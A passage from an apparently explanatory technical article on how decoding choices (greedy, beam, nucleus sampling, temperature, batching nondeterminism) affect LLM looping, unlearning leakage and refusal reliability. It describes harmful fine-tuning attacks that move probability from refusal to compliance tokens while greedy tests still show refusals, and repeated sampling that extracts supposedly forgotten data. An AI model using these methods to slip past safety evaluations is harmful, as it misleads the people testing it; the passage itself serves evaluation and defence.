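| Beam search, width 2 | 1.38 | 0.07 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.2, end marker always kept | 0.04 | 0.01 |

With greedy decoding, 37.91 percent of responses from the smallest version of GPT-2 reached the 500-token limit. Some of these might have ended later, so the figure shows that long responses are common but doesn't prove that any are infinite.

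### Two repairs

The first repair makes top-k and nucleus sampling always keep the end marker. Rescaling can only raise its probability, so the marker still has probability at least $\xi$ at every step and the original proof applies. Welleck and colleagues attribute the few long responses that remain in the table to the 1,500-token limit.

This repair does not help greedy decoding, which would still pick a token other than the end marker. The second repair therefore changes the model so that the end marker's probability rises at every step. After $t$ steps it is at least $1-(1-\varepsilon)^{t+1}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that the developer chooses. Once this bound exceeds one half, the end marker is the most probable token and greedy decoding must stop. Welleck and colleagues also prove that beam search stops soon afterwards.

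With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the end marker is certain to become the most likely token after about 693 steps, and none of the recurrent networks' responses reached 1,500 tokens. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, this is certain only after about 6,900 steps, and a few responses reached 1,500 tokens. For GPT-2, the repair cut the share of overlong responses from 37.91 percent to zero, but it raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, from 20.92 to 27.25.

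The self-terminating model has a built-in deadline, which has to suit the task. A model that needs 30,000 tokens to work through a problem would need $\varepsilon$ below about 0.00002, or the rising probability of ending could cut it off partway. Most systems instead set a length limit, which makes every response end under any sampler but doesn't ensure that it contains an answer. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) counts cases in which a model reaches its 32,000-token limit while still reasoning and never gives an answer.

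### Endless repetition in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, have made repetition a serious problem again. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open-weight models on problems from a US high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperatures. A version of DeepSeek's R1 with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76 percent of responses, compared with 37 percent for a version with 32 billion. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of responses, while the larger model whose outputs it was trained on looped in 4 percent.

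Pipis and colleagues trace much of this to steps that the smaller model could not learn. Suppose the larger model moves forward with probability 0.7 and goes back to the start with probability 0.3. The smaller model hasn't learned which of five ways forward is right, so it gives each of them 0.14 and gives 0.3 to going back. Greedy decoding then goes back every time, even though the total probability of moving forward is 0.7. A higher temperature gets the model out of the loop, but the model still hasn't learned the right step. In an artificial version of this task, the trained model's responses at temperature 1 were 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner.

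Commercial models have similar problems. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, because lower values may cause looping. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found severe repetition in most of the reasoning models it tested, both open and closed.

Once a loop has started, truncation can make it inescapable. Each repetition makes the next one more likely. When the token that continues the loop reaches a probability of 0.9, nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$ excludes every other token. If this happens at every position in the repeated text, the loop is locked. Chen and Wang fed repeated text to eleven models and found that this setting locked between 71 and 100 percent of the repeated passages, while plain sampling locked none.

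In practice, exact locks cause only some of the problems. Chen and Wang also had two models write structured text, such as tables and lists, 360 times each, with a limit of 3,000 tokens.

| Sampler | Qwen3-4B: loops that reached the limit | Llama-3.1-8B: loops that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' recommended settings | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24 | 0 |

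Without truncation, it is always possible to escape a loop, yet most of the loops at temperature 0.6 still ran to the length limit. The objection about tiny probabilities also applies to escape, because a tiny chance of escaping is little better than none when the response has only 3,000 tokens.

Another remedy is to lower the logits of tokens that would continue a repetition. If the penalty has a maximum, a confident enough model can stay locked in the loop. For example, a penalty of 2 only raises the probability needed for a lock from 0.9 to 0.985. Chen and Wang prove that a penalty that keeps growing with each repetition eventually ends the loop, provided that tokens not yet in the text keep some minimum probability. They added a growing penalty to DRY, a popular method whose penalty stops growing in text with many line breaks, colons or quotation marks. In 1,800 structured responses from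 five models, the number of loops that reached the limit fell from 150 to 0.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding removes tokens that would break a rule, however probable they are. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that at each step, a checker identifies these tokens, and the software sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. The checker has to look ahead. *ChopChop* (2025) requires that the text so far always have at least one continuation that would satisfy the rule.

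Suppose a program needs a reply in JSON, a standard data format, with one field called "approved" that is either true or false. Once the model has written the field's name and the colon, the checker allows only tokens that lead to "true" or "false", even if the model's most probable continuation is "it depends". Temperature can change which of the two the model writes, but it can't restore a removed token, whose logit is minus infinity and remains so when divided by any positive temperature. Nor does temperature change which tokens are allowed, because the rule doesn't depend on probabilities. Greedy decoding, beam search and best-of-n choose from the same set, so the format is guaranteed under all of them.

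Constrained decoding software has to apply the rule before truncation, since top-k might otherwise keep only forbidden tokens and leave nothing to choose from. The response also has to finish, because an incomplete JSON object is not valid JSON. It may never finish if the format allows lists of any length, since, as Chen and Wang note, constrained decoding does not stop a model from repeating a valid entry.

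An output's meaning is much harder to guarantee than its format. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) used constrained decoding to write plans for agents that act in physical environments, such as a plan to walk to a computer and pick up the mouse. Constraining the format eliminated malformed plans, but a well-formed plan can still fail to reach its goal or attempt an action before it is possible. Ruling out those errors required a second set of constraints, on the actions.

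What constrained decoding can guarantee depends on what a checker can decide from partial text. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, for example, guarantees that certain programs finish and run without errors, which goes well beyond format. *AGDecode* (2026) describes such constraints as much more complex and slower to apply than constraints on format. Nobody has a checker that can always tell whether a text gives instructions for making a nerve agent. Software can easily enforce a list of banned words, but the instructions could use synonyms or another language. A trained classifier can take meaning into account, but it makes mistakes, so constrained decoding would guarantee only that the text passes the classifier.

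A format rule can even make a forbidden answer more likely. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that moving probability from invalid outputs to valid ones generally improves answers. However, suppose the rule in the four-token example requires a numbered list of steps. The checker removes the three refusals, A, B and C, because they are ordinary sentences, and the probability of the forbidden answer rises from 0.001 to 1. To avoid this, the format has to allow refusals.

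## Why a safe greedy answer says little about sampled ones

Safety tests often use greedy decoding, which in principle gives the same answer to a prompt every time. Most chat systems sample instead. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) lists "greedy decoding only" among the common flaws in safety testing. This flaw is more serious when sampled answers differ more from the greedy one.

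### Greedy, most probable and typical responses

The greedy response, the most probable response and a typical response can be three different texts. In the earlier example with first tokens X (0.6) and Y (0.4), greedy decoding missed the most probable response. Suppose X begins a refusal and Y begins the forbidden answer. The greedy refusal might have a probability of only 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, because refusals can be worded in many ways, while the forbidden answer has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Switching from greedy decoding to beam search could then produce the forbidden answer instead of the refusal.

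The most probable response can be one that almost never appears. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, with probability $0.6^{100}$, or about $6.5 \times 10^{-23}$. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is 11 million times less likely, but there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ such sequences, and their combined probability is 8 percent. About 97 percent of runs contain between 50 and 70 heads.

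Greedy decoding on this coin would give heads every time. A tester who used it to check whether the coin ever lands tails would find no tails, although practically every real run has dozens.

Translation models behave similarly. In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne used exact search to find the most probable translation of every sentence in an English–German test set. For more than half of the sentences, that translation was empty. GPT-2's empty responses under very wide beams fit the same pattern.

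### What a passed greedy test rules out

A refusal under greedy decoding shows only that each chosen token was at least as probable as any other single token at that step. The other tokens can still be far more probable in total, because with a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, the top token's probability can be barely above $1/N$. In the worst case, the most probable first token begins a refusal and every other token begins a forbidden answer, so the model refuses under greedy decoding but gives a forbidden answer almost every time under plain sampling.

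A tester who also records the probability $P$ of the greedy response can bound the failure probability under plain sampling. If that response is acceptable, the failure probability is at most $1 - P$. BEAVER would give the same upper bound after finding one acceptable response. In the four-token example, with one fixed response per token, $P$ is 0.90, so the bound is 0.10, while the actual failure probability is 0.001. For a response of several hundred tokens, $P$ is usually so small that the bound is close to 1.

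### Testing whether a model has forgotten

The best evidence on how far greedy and sampled answers differ comes from research on unlearning, or training a model to forget something, such as a person's private details or a copyrighted book. Researchers usually check whether the model has forgotten the material by asking about it and reading the greedy answer.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, sample many answers instead. For one question, they draw $n$ responses, count the number $s$ that leak the information, and compute an upper bound on the probability $q$ that the next response will leak it:

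$$q \le B(1-\alpha;\ s+1,\ n-s)$$

Here $B(1-\alpha; a, b)$ is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ has probability $1-\alpha$. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which holds with confidence $1-\alpha$ and requires no assumptions about the model. If no response leaks, it simplifies to $1-\alpha^{1/n}$, so after 1,024 clean responses, we can be 95 percent confident that $q$ is below 0.3 percent. When the judge gives a graded score instead of a yes or no, Scholten and colleagues use a looser bound, which adds a margin of about 4 percentage points for 1,024 responses.

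They applied the first bound to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. A response counted as a leak if it contained the keyword that answered the question. With greedy decoding, the model seemed to have forgotten the books, but the upper bound was above 10 percent for 38 percent of the questions.

The model did not necessarily leak more than 10 percent of the time on the 38 percent of questions whose upper bound was above 10 percent. An upper bound can be high because there are few samples. With 28 responses and no leaks, for example, it is 10.1 percent at 95 percent confidence. But if every question had the same number of samples, the model must have leaked at least once on each question with a bound above 10 percent. A question with no leaks would have the lowest bound, and the bound was 10 percent or less for the other 62 percent of questions.

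Scholten and colleagues also drew 1,024 responses to a single question about a fictional author. Some pairs of unlearning methods had identical scores under greedy decoding but very different distributions of sampled scores. They found that in each of three models, sampled responses to one harmful request were more toxic on average than the greedy response.

Their remedy adds a term to the training objective that concentrates the model's probability on fewer tokens when a question concerns the forgotten material, so sampled answers stay close to the greedy one. A second term keeps answers to other questions varied. The sampler can also switch to temperature 0 whenever the model's average confidence in its response exceeds a threshold, but this part of the protection is a sampler setting, not a property of the weights.

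### Leak@k

A bound on one response understates the risk from a user who asks the same question many times. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore measure the worst of $k$ responses:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

$S_j$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how much response $j$ gives away. With a yes-or-no judge, leak@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ responses leaks. To estimate it, they draw $n = 200$ responses per question and average over every possible choice of $k$ of them. If $c$ of the 200 leak, the estimate is

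$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For a question on which 2 of the 200 responses leak, leak@1 is 0.01 and leak@128 is 0.87.

Reisizadeh and colleagues used three benchmarks. TOFU has questions about 200 fictional authors, 20 of whom the model has to forget. MUSE-News has questions about BBC news articles, and WMDP has multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The table gives TOFU results for a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 under plain sampling. The judge is a separate model that checks whether a response implies the true answer. GradDiff, NPO, BLUR-NPO and LoUK are existing unlearning methods, and RULE is their new method.

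| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| NPO with the entropy term | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.655 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.602 |
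| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 |

Scholten and colleagues proposed the entropy term as a training remedy. It made NPO slightly worse in this test, but they had developed it on a different model, and the test did not include the switch to temperature 0.

On MUSE-News, the average score for NPO rose from 0.23 with one response to 0.94 with 128. On TOFU, leakage barely grew with the number of responses $k$ under nucleus sampling with $p = 0.2$, even at temperature 1. This makes sense because whenever the top token has a probability of at least 0.2, that setting keeps only that token, as greedy decoding does.

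Leaks often depend on one early token. One question asked the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. In the responses that leaked it, the model had given the "4" after the pound sign a probability of only 0.18, but by the last digits it gave the correct one a probability of 0.86. Greedy decoding never picks that unlikely "4". The four-token example assumed for simplicity that the first token determines whether the answer leaks, and that is nearly true of a real model here.

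### Greedy decoding gets the average about right

Greedy decoding does not always understate leakage. For NPO on TOFU, 19.0 percent of greedy answers leaked, compared with 20.5 percent of sampled answers. For GradDiff, the rate was higher under greedy decoding (29.5 percent) than under sampling (26.1 percent). Reisizadeh and colleagues explain why the averages are so close by splitting the 400 questions according to the greedy result:

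| Greedy answer | Share of questions | Share of sampled answers that leak |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 81% | 10.7% |
| Leaks | 19% | 62.4% |

Sampling shifts the two groups' leak rates in opposite directions, and the shifts nearly cancel out. A greedy test can therefore estimate the average leak rate over many questions fairly well. It also gives some information about each question, since questions with a safe greedy answer leak much less often than the others. But those questions still leak 10.7 percent of the time under sampling, and a guarantee about a particular secret depends on the rate for that question.

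### Memory or guesswork?

A model can also give the right answer without remembering it. One MUSE-News question is which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. As a control, Reisizadeh and colleagues include a model retrained without the articles to be forgotten. Its greedy answer was irrelevant, but the worst of its 64 sampled answers gave the correct number, 669. In another example, the retrained model correctly answered that hackers had stolen 100 gigabytes of data. These may be lucky guesses, or the model may have picked up clues from the remaining training data.

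TOFU is a cleaner test, because its questions are about fictional writers and a model that never saw their profiles can only guess. The retrained model still scored 0.169 with one response and 0.622 with 128. Many of the questions are guessable, such as which genre a writer works in. BLUR-NPO and LoUK score below the retrained model at every $k$ in the table, so their scores are no evidence that those models remember anything. NPO and GradDiff score above it, by 0.12 and 0.21 at $k = 128$. That excess is much better evidence of incomplete forgetting than the raw scores of 0.745 and 0.835.

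Guessing matters even more for multiple-choice tests. With four options, a model that picks at random has a 90 percent chance of choosing the right one at least once in eight tries. But on WMDP, the model unlearned with NPO scored 26 percent for every $k$. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90 percent of the time, and when they asked for free-form answers, it wrote gibberish. A flat leakage curve can therefore mean that unlearning has damaged the model.

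Whether guesses count as failures depends on the guarantee. If the guarantee is that the model retains no trace of a person's data, a model retrained without that data meets it by definition, so a fair test should subtract the retrained model's score. If the guarantee is that no response will contain a dangerous instruction, a correct guess is as harmful as a memorized answer.

### Training on sampled leaks

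Ordinary unlearning trains the model against a fixed list of answers, so other wordings of the same information can survive. RULE extends the list with the model's own leaks. After an initial round of ordinary unlearning, it repeats three steps:

1. Sample many responses to each question about the forgotten material.
2. Add the responses that leak to the list of answers to forget.
3. Train the model on the longer list, along with examples of what it should retain.

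On TOFU, this reduced leak@128 to 0.041, and the model's answers about the authors it was meant to remember did not get worse. The result on MUSE-News was much weaker. RULE scored 0.68 at $k = 128$, compared with 0.79 for BLUR-NPO, and unlearning lowered the model's score on the material it should retain from 0.32 to 0.20.

The TOFU score is also far below 0.622, the score of a model that never saw the data. RULE has apparently taught the model to avoid the right answers, not just forget them. This is useful for keeping certain text out of responses, but it could in principle backfire for privacy, because someone who samples enough guesses might notice which plausible answer never appears. RULE also uses an automatic judge to find leaks during training, so some of the improvement may be specific to similar judges.

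### When the top token stays safe and the rest does not

A similar gap appears in refusals, and guessing cannot explain it. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), and harmful examples in that data can undo its safety training. In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose a defence that developers apply once, before any customer fine-tunes the model.

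*The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding* (ICML 2026) finds that after harmful fine-tuning, a defended model looks safe under greedy decoding but is unsafe under sampling. The attack moves probability from refusal tokens to compliance tokens while leaving the most likely token unchanged. The paper calls this "compliant leakage".

In terms of the four-token example, such an attack might change the probabilities as follows:

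| | A (refusal) | B (refusal) | C (refusal) | D (forbidden answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| After the attack | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

Greedy decoding refuses in both cases, but the failure probability under plain sampling rises from 0.1 percent to 35 percent. According to the study, Booster misses this shift because its training penalty covers one attack step and one token at a time. The proposed fix works during the customer's fine-tuning and penalises the shift over the whole attack. The study reports that this consistently reduces harmful responses under sampling.

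### When greedy decoding is what runs

These results don't refute a greedy guarantee for a system that uses only greedy decoding. If such a system's greedy response to a prompt is a refusal, its failure probability for that prompt is zero, whatever probability the weights give to D. Such systems are common. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) mentions benchmark tests, software checks and models that grade other models' answers.

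The guarantee assumes that the server picks the same top token every time. Many servers do not, even at temperature 0, because computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many models use. The next number above 1 that this format can represent is 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

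A server usually processes several users' requests in one batch. The order in which the software adds numbers depends partly on the batch's size, so other users' requests can change the last digits of a model's logits. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one has the higher logit. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) imagine a recipe in which "eggs" has probability 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny rounding difference swaps them, and everything after that word can change.

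In the 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines writes that nearly all language model services are nondeterministic, mainly because server load varies (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the post's main experiment, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different responses, according to a forum summary.

### How often the top token changes

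Batching rarely changes the top token at any one step. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran a small Qwen model on the same text, first alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19 percent), always where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. When they repeated the run alone, nothing changed.

A small chance of a change at each token becomes a large chance over a whole response. If each token had an independent 0.19 percent chance of changing, about half of all 400-token responses would contain at least one change. On a set of school maths problems, 53.8 percent of one model's greedy responses differed between the two batch sizes. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on 12 combinations of graphics chip, number of chips and batch size. Across these combinations, the standard deviation of its greedy accuracy on a mathematics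 contest was 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in a 32-bit format.

Most of these changes do not affect safety. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared three small models' answers at temperature 0 under different batch conditions. An automatic scorer flagged 63 answers as possible switches between refusing and complying. Manual review confirmed only 17, which implies a rate of about 0.16 percent. In a larger comparison of 15 models, 159 changes were from complying to refusing, and 81 were from refusing to complying, the dangerous direction.

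Total failure rates can vary more. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) ran the same model twice on a set of harmful requests with the same greedy settings. Only 63 percent of the responses were identical, and the share of unsafe responses was 3.9 percent in one run and 3.0 percent in the other. That difference in unsafe responses is nearly as large as the full range the study found across temperatures from 0 to 1. Switching software can change failure rates even more. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, cites a study in which the success rate of jailbreaks differed by 8.9 percentage points between programs running identical weights.

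### Making greedy decoding deterministic

Operators can remove the effect of batch size by using software that always adds numbers in the same order. Kadadekar reran 55 answers that the scorer had flagged as changing with the batch. With standard software, 22 of them changed again, and with the fixed order none did. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent from fixing the order in its own system, compared with 61.5 percent in the Thinking Machines post. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changes with 32-bit numbers, which take roughly twice the memory and computation.

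Joshi and colleagues argue that determinism should not be the default, because tests on a deterministic system miss rare but dangerous responses. This is a good reason to test by sampling, but an operator can still run the model deterministically afterwards.

A tester without special software can still check how fragile a greedy refusal is by recording the gap between the top two logits at each step. If rounding can shift any logit by at most $r$, the top token cannot change when the gap is more than $2r$. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty use this rule, with a measured estimate of $r$, to set a target gap when training a model. Their training reduced the share of maths responses that differed between batch sizes from 53.8 to 38.1 percent, but it also lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points and could not guarantee that every gap was wide enough.

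In the original four-token example, A's logit is 2.4 higher than B's, so rounding is very unlikely to matter. After the hypothetical attack, A's logit is only 0.03 higher than D's, which is within the range where Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw the top token change. A greedy test would record a refusal in both cases, but in the second, a different batch size alone could produce the forbidden answer.

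## What temperature does to rare outputs

Raising the temperature moves a sampler from greedy decoding, at $T = 0$, towards random text. Changing it can make a rare token thousands of times more or less likely. But no temperature above 0 rules a token out, and the top-ranked token stays the same at every temperature, as *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes.

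### The power rule

At temperature $T$, the softmax makes each token's probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $z$ is its logit. When we divide the probabilities of two tokens $a$ and $b$, the denominators cancel:

$$\frac{P_T(a)}{P_T(b)} = e^{(z_a - z_b)/T} = \left(\frac{P_1(a)}{P_1(b)}\right)^{1/T}$$

Temperature therefore raises the ratio of any two token probabilities to the power $1/T$. In the original four-token example, the refusal token A is 900 times as likely as the forbidden token D at temperature 1. At temperature 2 it is only 30 times as likely, because 30 is the square root of 900, and at temperature 0.5 it is 900², or 810,000, times as likely. Rescaling the four probabilities to sum to 1 gives this table:

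| Temperature | A | B | C | D (forbidden answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.04% | 0.00012% |
| 1 | 90% | 8% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 77.7% | 15.5% | 5.9% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 67.7% | 20.2% | 9.8% | 2.3% |

The forbidden answer appears once in about 44 responses at temperature 2 and once in about 817,000 at temperature 0.5. With the same weights and prompt, a guarantee that the model fails with probability at most 0.0001 is false at temperature 1 but true at temperatures below about 0.74.

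Lowering the temperature helps only if the safe tokens are clearly ahead. After the hypothetical fine-tuning attack in the previous section, A had a probability of 0.36 and D had 0.35. At temperature 0.1, the sampler would still pick D 43 percent of the time, more often than at temperature 1, because the lower temperature removes B and C but barely separates A from D. Greedy decoding would pick D only if rounding put it ahead of A. A very low temperature is therefore not a safe substitute for greedy decoding when two tokens are nearly tied. *Q-resafe* (2025) gives an example in which lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 turned a refusal into a harmful answer, although a single example could be due to chance.

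### Why high temperature mostly produces nonsense

Real vocabularies are much larger than four tokens. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.99 and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.01 equally, so each has a probability of one in ten million. The top token's probability falls to 32 percent at temperature 1.5 and to 3 percent at temperature 2. At temperature 2, each of the other tokens is still about 3,100 times less likely than the top token, but together they have a probability of 97 percent.

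Almost all of these tokens would make no sense in context. If every step looked like this one, the chance of choosing the top token ten times in a row at temperature 1.5 would be about one in 100,000. Instructions for something dangerous need hundreds of sensible tokens to be usable, so they become garbled along with everything else.

A long tail can even make the forbidden answer less likely. Suppose the four tokens from the example share 0.99 of the probability in their original proportions, and 100,000 nonsense tokens share the other 0.01. The last column shows the probability of D if the sampler also keeps only the 20 most probable tokens.

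| Temperature | Refusals (A, B, C) | Forbidden answer (D) | Nonsense | D with top-k, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 0.10% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.5 | 35.3% | 0.30% | 64.4% | 0.83% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 0.10% | 95.8% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.02% | 99.6% | 5.4% |

Without truncation, D becomes three times as likely at temperature 1.5, then less likely as the temperature rises further. Raising the temperature makes a token more likely only while its logit is below the probability-weighted average logit. At temperature 1, that average is close to A's logit, so raising the temperature makes D more likely. Once nonsense tokens hold most of the probability, the average drops below D's logit, and raising the temperature further makes D less likely.

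With top-k, the probability of D, the forbidden answer, keeps rising with temperature. Top-k removes the nonsense that would otherwise take probability from D, but keeps D because it ranks fourth. Top-k, which people add to keep text readable at high temperatures, can therefore make those temperatures more dangerous.

### Truncation before or after temperature

For top-k, the order of the two steps doesn't matter, because temperature doesn't change the ranking and the sampler keeps the same $k$ tokens either way. For nucleus sampling, the order already mattered in the four-token example, and it matters far more with a large vocabulary. Take the distribution with one token at 0.99, and let $p = 0.9$. If the sampler truncates first, it keeps only the top token, so temperature has no effect. If it first applies a temperature of 2, the top token's probability falls to 3 percent, and the nucleus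 needs almost 90,000 of the other tokens to reach 0.9.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with Llama 3.1 (8B) in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. With nucleus sampling at $p = 0.9$ and no other truncation, their detector classified 70.5 percent of responses as degenerate text at temperature 1.5 and 99.97 percent at temperature 2, as expected from the arithmetic when software applies the temperature before truncating. They switched that model to a different truncation method, which kept its text coherent. For the other six models, they used both nucleus sampling and top-k, with $k$ of 20 or 64.

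### How one early token redirects a response

In the four-token example, the first token decides whether the model refuses. Howard and colleagues found that real refusals also depend heavily on the opening. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5 (7B) refused 91 harmful requests in one benchmark, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43 percent of sampled responses to refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of these did not start like any known refusal, and the rest refused in different words.

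A different opening often still leads to a refusal. On the same benchmark, Qwen2.5 still refused 93 percent of the prompts at temperature 2 that it had refused under greedy decoding. But once one or two unlikely tokens have started an answer, the rest may be quite probable, as with the leaked price of the driving test.

In the main experiment, Howard and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts at each of three temperatures, with a limit of 128 tokens per response. A panel of three judge models classified each response as a refusal or not. The table shows results for four of the seven models tested, on the largest set of prompts, which contains requests without jailbreak tricks.

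| Model | Greedy refusals kept at T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 98.5% | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 96.5% | 94.9% | 93.0% |
| Gemma 4 (E4B) | 94.0% | 90.6% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3.8 (27B) | 94.5% | 92.8% | 84.0% |

Raising the temperature turned some refusals into nonsense, but it also increased coherent answers. The share of refused prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries rose from 3 percent at temperature 1 to 16 percent at temperature 2 for Llama, and from 17 to 38 percent for Gemma 4 (E4B). These are not rates of harm, since the models had also refused some harmless prompts.

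Howard and colleagues propose a sampler that first decodes greedily for a few tokens. If the text starts like a refusal and continues like one, the sampler returns the greedy response. Otherwise it discards those tokens and samples at the chosen temperature. At temperature 2, the method raised the average share of refusals kept from 91.9 to 98.3 percent and added 2 to 4 percent to the typical response time. Most of the refusals still lost had unusual openings that the check failed to recognise. The method also does not help when the model answers a harmful prompt under greedy decoding.

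### Measurements between temperature 0 and 1

Most deployed systems use temperatures of 1 or below. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested this range on four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds per temperature and no truncation. This gave 20 responses per request from each model, and 70,080 in all. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

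For 18 to 28 percent of requests, depending on the model, the 20 responses did not all get the same label. Many of these differences involved the middle label, partial compliance. The share of requests with mixed labels averaged 24.9 percent across the four models when all three labels were used, 17.8 percent when partial compliance counted as compliance, and 11.4 percent when it counted as refusal.

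Pooling four temperatures mixes the effect of temperature with ordinary random variation, so the rates at each temperature are more informative. The next table gives the percentage of requests whose label changed across the five seeds.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 (12B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen 3 (8B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
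| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

The instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses share a label. By that standard, 89 percent of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22 percent of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Models' responses seem to vary most when it is debatable whether a request is harmful, so the overall rate is a poor guide to requests about topics such as nerve agents.

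Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0 percent of responses, so it did not rise with instability. Larsen suggests that sampling at higher temperatures may make answers less coherent. Another explanation is that randomness turns some answers into refusals as well as some refusals into answers.

### Why labels change at temperature 0

Larsen found that labels changed for 5 to 12 percent of requests at temperature 0, even though greedy decoding should give the same response with every seed. One reason is that the responses differed, probably because of rounding. All five responses were identical for 73.4 percent of requests with Llama but only 17.6 percent with Qwen 2.5.

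The other reason was the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1 and so could label the same text differently each time. Among requests with five identical responses, it gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, this inconsistency would account for about 51 of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5 but only one or two of the 45 or so for Llama. This estimate is rough because identical responses may be easier or harder to judge than others.

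Setting the judge's temperature to 0 would reduce this noise but might not eliminate it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering a judge's temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. The increase in Larsen's rates between temperatures 0 and 1 is therefore better evidence about temperature than the rates themselves.

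### When temperature seems to make little difference

In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) asked whether temperature makes quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and computation, riskier. They tested nine models at three levels of precision and six temperatures from 0 to 1, and used a panel of six models to judge about 322,000 responses.

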